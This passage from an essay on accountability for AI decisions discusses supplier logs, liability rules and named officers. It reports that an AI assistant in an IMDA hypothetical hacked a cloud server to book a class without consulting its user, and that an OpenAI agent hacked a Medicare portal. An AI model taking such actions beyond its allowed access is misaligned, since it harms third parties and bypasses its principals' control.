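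The resignation didn't determine what the parents would get either. The cabinet had promised each affected family €30,000 a few weeks before it resigned, and officials were still working through claims years later. Larger losses had to be assessed individually, which required staff, files and a budget. These remain when a minister resigns, but she can no longer speed up their use.

### The evidence is somewhere else

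The Australian and Dutch governments held most of the files that investigators needed, but an office that rents an AI system may not. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its records may show the AI service's inputs and outputs, but they often omit the model version, the full prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds that shaped the result. Several companies may each hold some of that information, and if nobody kept a record of changes, it may be impossible to establish which configuration produced the decision.

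Suppose the woman asks in October why the office stopped her payments in May, and the supplier has replaced the model twice since then. The office can show her the travel record and the recommendation, but it can't rerun the old model to see whether her address or her flights made the difference. The supplier might be able to rerun it if it kept a copy, but she has no contract with the supplier and no obvious way to compel it to help.

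The Australian government's guidance page *Accountability* recommends that agencies keep records of an official's reasoning wherever a decision requires judgement, and decide what information she needs to oversee the AI. Those records would help explain the official's part in a decision. To explain the AI's part, the office would need a contract that required the supplier to log the version and settings behind each decision, keep the logs for as long as claimants can appeal, and hand them over on request. An officer can insist on these terms before the office signs, but without them she can only ask the supplier for the logs after a failure.

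### The assistant that broke into a server

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines how private law might divide responsibility among the companies involved. It reports discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, who did not speak for their institutions.

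They worked through an invented case in which Alice tells her AI assistant to book her a place in a popular class when bookings open at midnight. She has told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. Her card details are in a document stored by a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into the company's servers. This disrupts the company's business and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the assistant says it would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

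To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their loss. Each part is difficult. The company that sold the assistant had no dealings with the cloud company's other customers, so a court might find that it owed them no duty. Even if it did owe them one, it may have met it by testing the assistant properly. The cause would also be hard to prove because it could lie in the model's training, the assistant's design or Alice's instructions, and the assistant's written reasoning may not accurately show how it reached its decision.

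The loss must also be of a foreseeable type, though the law doesn't usually require anyone to foresee exactly how it will come about. A firm that deploys a trading agent can foresee that the agent may lose money, even if nobody imagined it would do so by stealing from other accounts. Hacking is harder to foresee when an agent has been asked to book a class. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable. But that reasoning would make every harm foreseeable, and courts would still need to decide which types count.

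Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases, but victims would struggle to prove their cases. The group also identified a mismatch between control and knowledge. The model's developer has the most control over how the model behaves but knows the least about where people will use it. A deployer like the benefits office knows its claimants but can't alter the underlying model. It would be reasonable to make the developer answer for testing the model's general behaviour and disclosing its known weaknesses, and to make the office answer for using the model on travel data.

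Contracts may not divide responsibility so sensibly. Each company can disclaim responsibility for what its product does and pass the risk to its customer, until it falls on the person least able to refuse it. IMDA suggests that the law might limit such disclaimers or presume certain facts in the victim's favour, but does not firmly recommend either.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

A case similar to Alice's soon occurred in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI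 agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so no supplier was withholding the evidence, but disclosure was still slow. By 12 August, its security team had recorded the breach in a review of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

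Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he criticised OpenAI's delay but said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. That was a fair question for the agency. The portal was old, and the minister responsible for it asked for its data to go to a better-protected site.

OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Eight days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said that OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Unlike the apologies that Grok produced, Kwon's came from someone with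 the authority to promise a change, and MPs could question him about it. But he was speaking for the company, and no individual at OpenAI is publicly known to have faced a penalty over the breach or the four weeks between its discovery and the email.

Nobody has been prosecuted either. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking", the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. A prosecution might have been difficult anyway, because hacking offences usually require intent and OpenAI said it never intended the agent to do this.

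Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review suggested a way around that difficulty, a "failure to prevent" offence, as one of its 18 recommendations. A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This resembles the standard for senior bankers, except that it applies to the company. The government accepted all the recommendations and also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents quickly. With the new offence, prosecutors would not have to find the one employee who knew enough to be guilty, but a company could be convicted without anyone in it having to answer personally.

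### Paying without proving fault

In Alice's case, the victims suffer losses even though everyone may have been careful. Strict liability would let them recover those losses without proving that anyone was at fault. The law already imposes it for some dangerous activities and defective products. For AI agents, IMDA describes a version in which one company pays the victim first and then recovers a share from the others. The victim would be paid without having to argue about training data and system design, which the companies would have to do among themselves.

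The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is a partial example. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. But the directive covers harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial loss, so it would not help a woman whose benefits stopped.

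Strict liability seems to give companies a reason to test their agents, because a company that must pay whenever its agent does harm saves money by preventing accidents. The Singapore group raised the concern that it would instead discourage care, since a company that tested its agent thoroughly would be as liable as one that didn't. The Business Times goes further, claiming that the incentive to test disappears. The group's worry about users is more convincing, since someone who bears none of the losses may let an agent act recklessly. Unlimited liability might also drive small companies out of the market. The group considered capping the amount, or confining strict liability to high-risk uses.

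No-fault compensation goes further by paying victims from a common fund, without a defendant. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since the 1970s. Injured people get treatment and part of their lost earnings, and in exchange they generally can't sue for compensation. A fund for AI errors could pay the woman's arrears within days. But the office would have less reason to fix its system, unless offices with more errors had to pay more into the fund.

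These arrangements give victims quite different things:

| Arrangement | What the victim must show | What she can get | Who answers to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Somebody's carelessness caused her loss | Compensation, and whatever emerges in evidence | The organisation, if she can afford to sue |
| Strict liability | The system caused her loss | Compensation, with little explanation | The organisation, but mainly by paying |
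| No-fault fund | She suffered a loss that the fund covers | Quick payment, probably limited | Nobody |
| Fine on the organisation | Nothing | Perhaps a regulator's published findings | Nobody directly |
| Named officer | Usually nothing | An explanation and an apology, as far as the officer can give them | One person |

The woman may want several of these. She needs the rent money first, and a fund can provide that better than even the most sincere officer. But if the fund pays her without investigating, she won't find out whether her payments will stop again next month. New Zealand separates compensation from investigation, and neither has to wait for the other. A patient injured by poor treatment gets money from the accident scheme and can also complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate the hospital and the individual doctor.

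### Can a named officer shield the organisation?

Organisations have a reason to want one person to blame. If the benefits office dismisses its AI officer after a scandal, the newspapers can write about the officer, and the office may face fewer questions about its budget, its single reviewer or its contract with the supplier. The officer would then be a moral crumple zone, despite the senior title. The supplier also benefits when newspapers write about a negligent official instead of its product.

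The usual alternative is to fine the organisation, but this can leave the people who made the decision unpunished. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine moved public money from one part of the state to another without penalising the people who had approved the use of nationality or compensating the parents. A private company loses more from a fine, but its owners or customers may bear the cost while the managers who made the decision keep their jobs.

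Regulators can penalise both an organisation and one of its officers for the same failure. After TSB's computer failure, they fined the bank and its chief information officer, and his penalty did not reduce what the bank owed.

An officer adds to the organisation's accountability, rather than replacing it, only if her departure does not end the inquiry or release anyone else from a duty. The office should still have to pay the woman, and the supplier should still have to produce its logs. The organisation should also not be allowed to pay a penalty imposed on the officer personally. The FCA's rules forbid a British financial firm to pay a penalty that the regulator has imposed on one of its employees, because otherwise the firm would bear the penalty instead of the employee.
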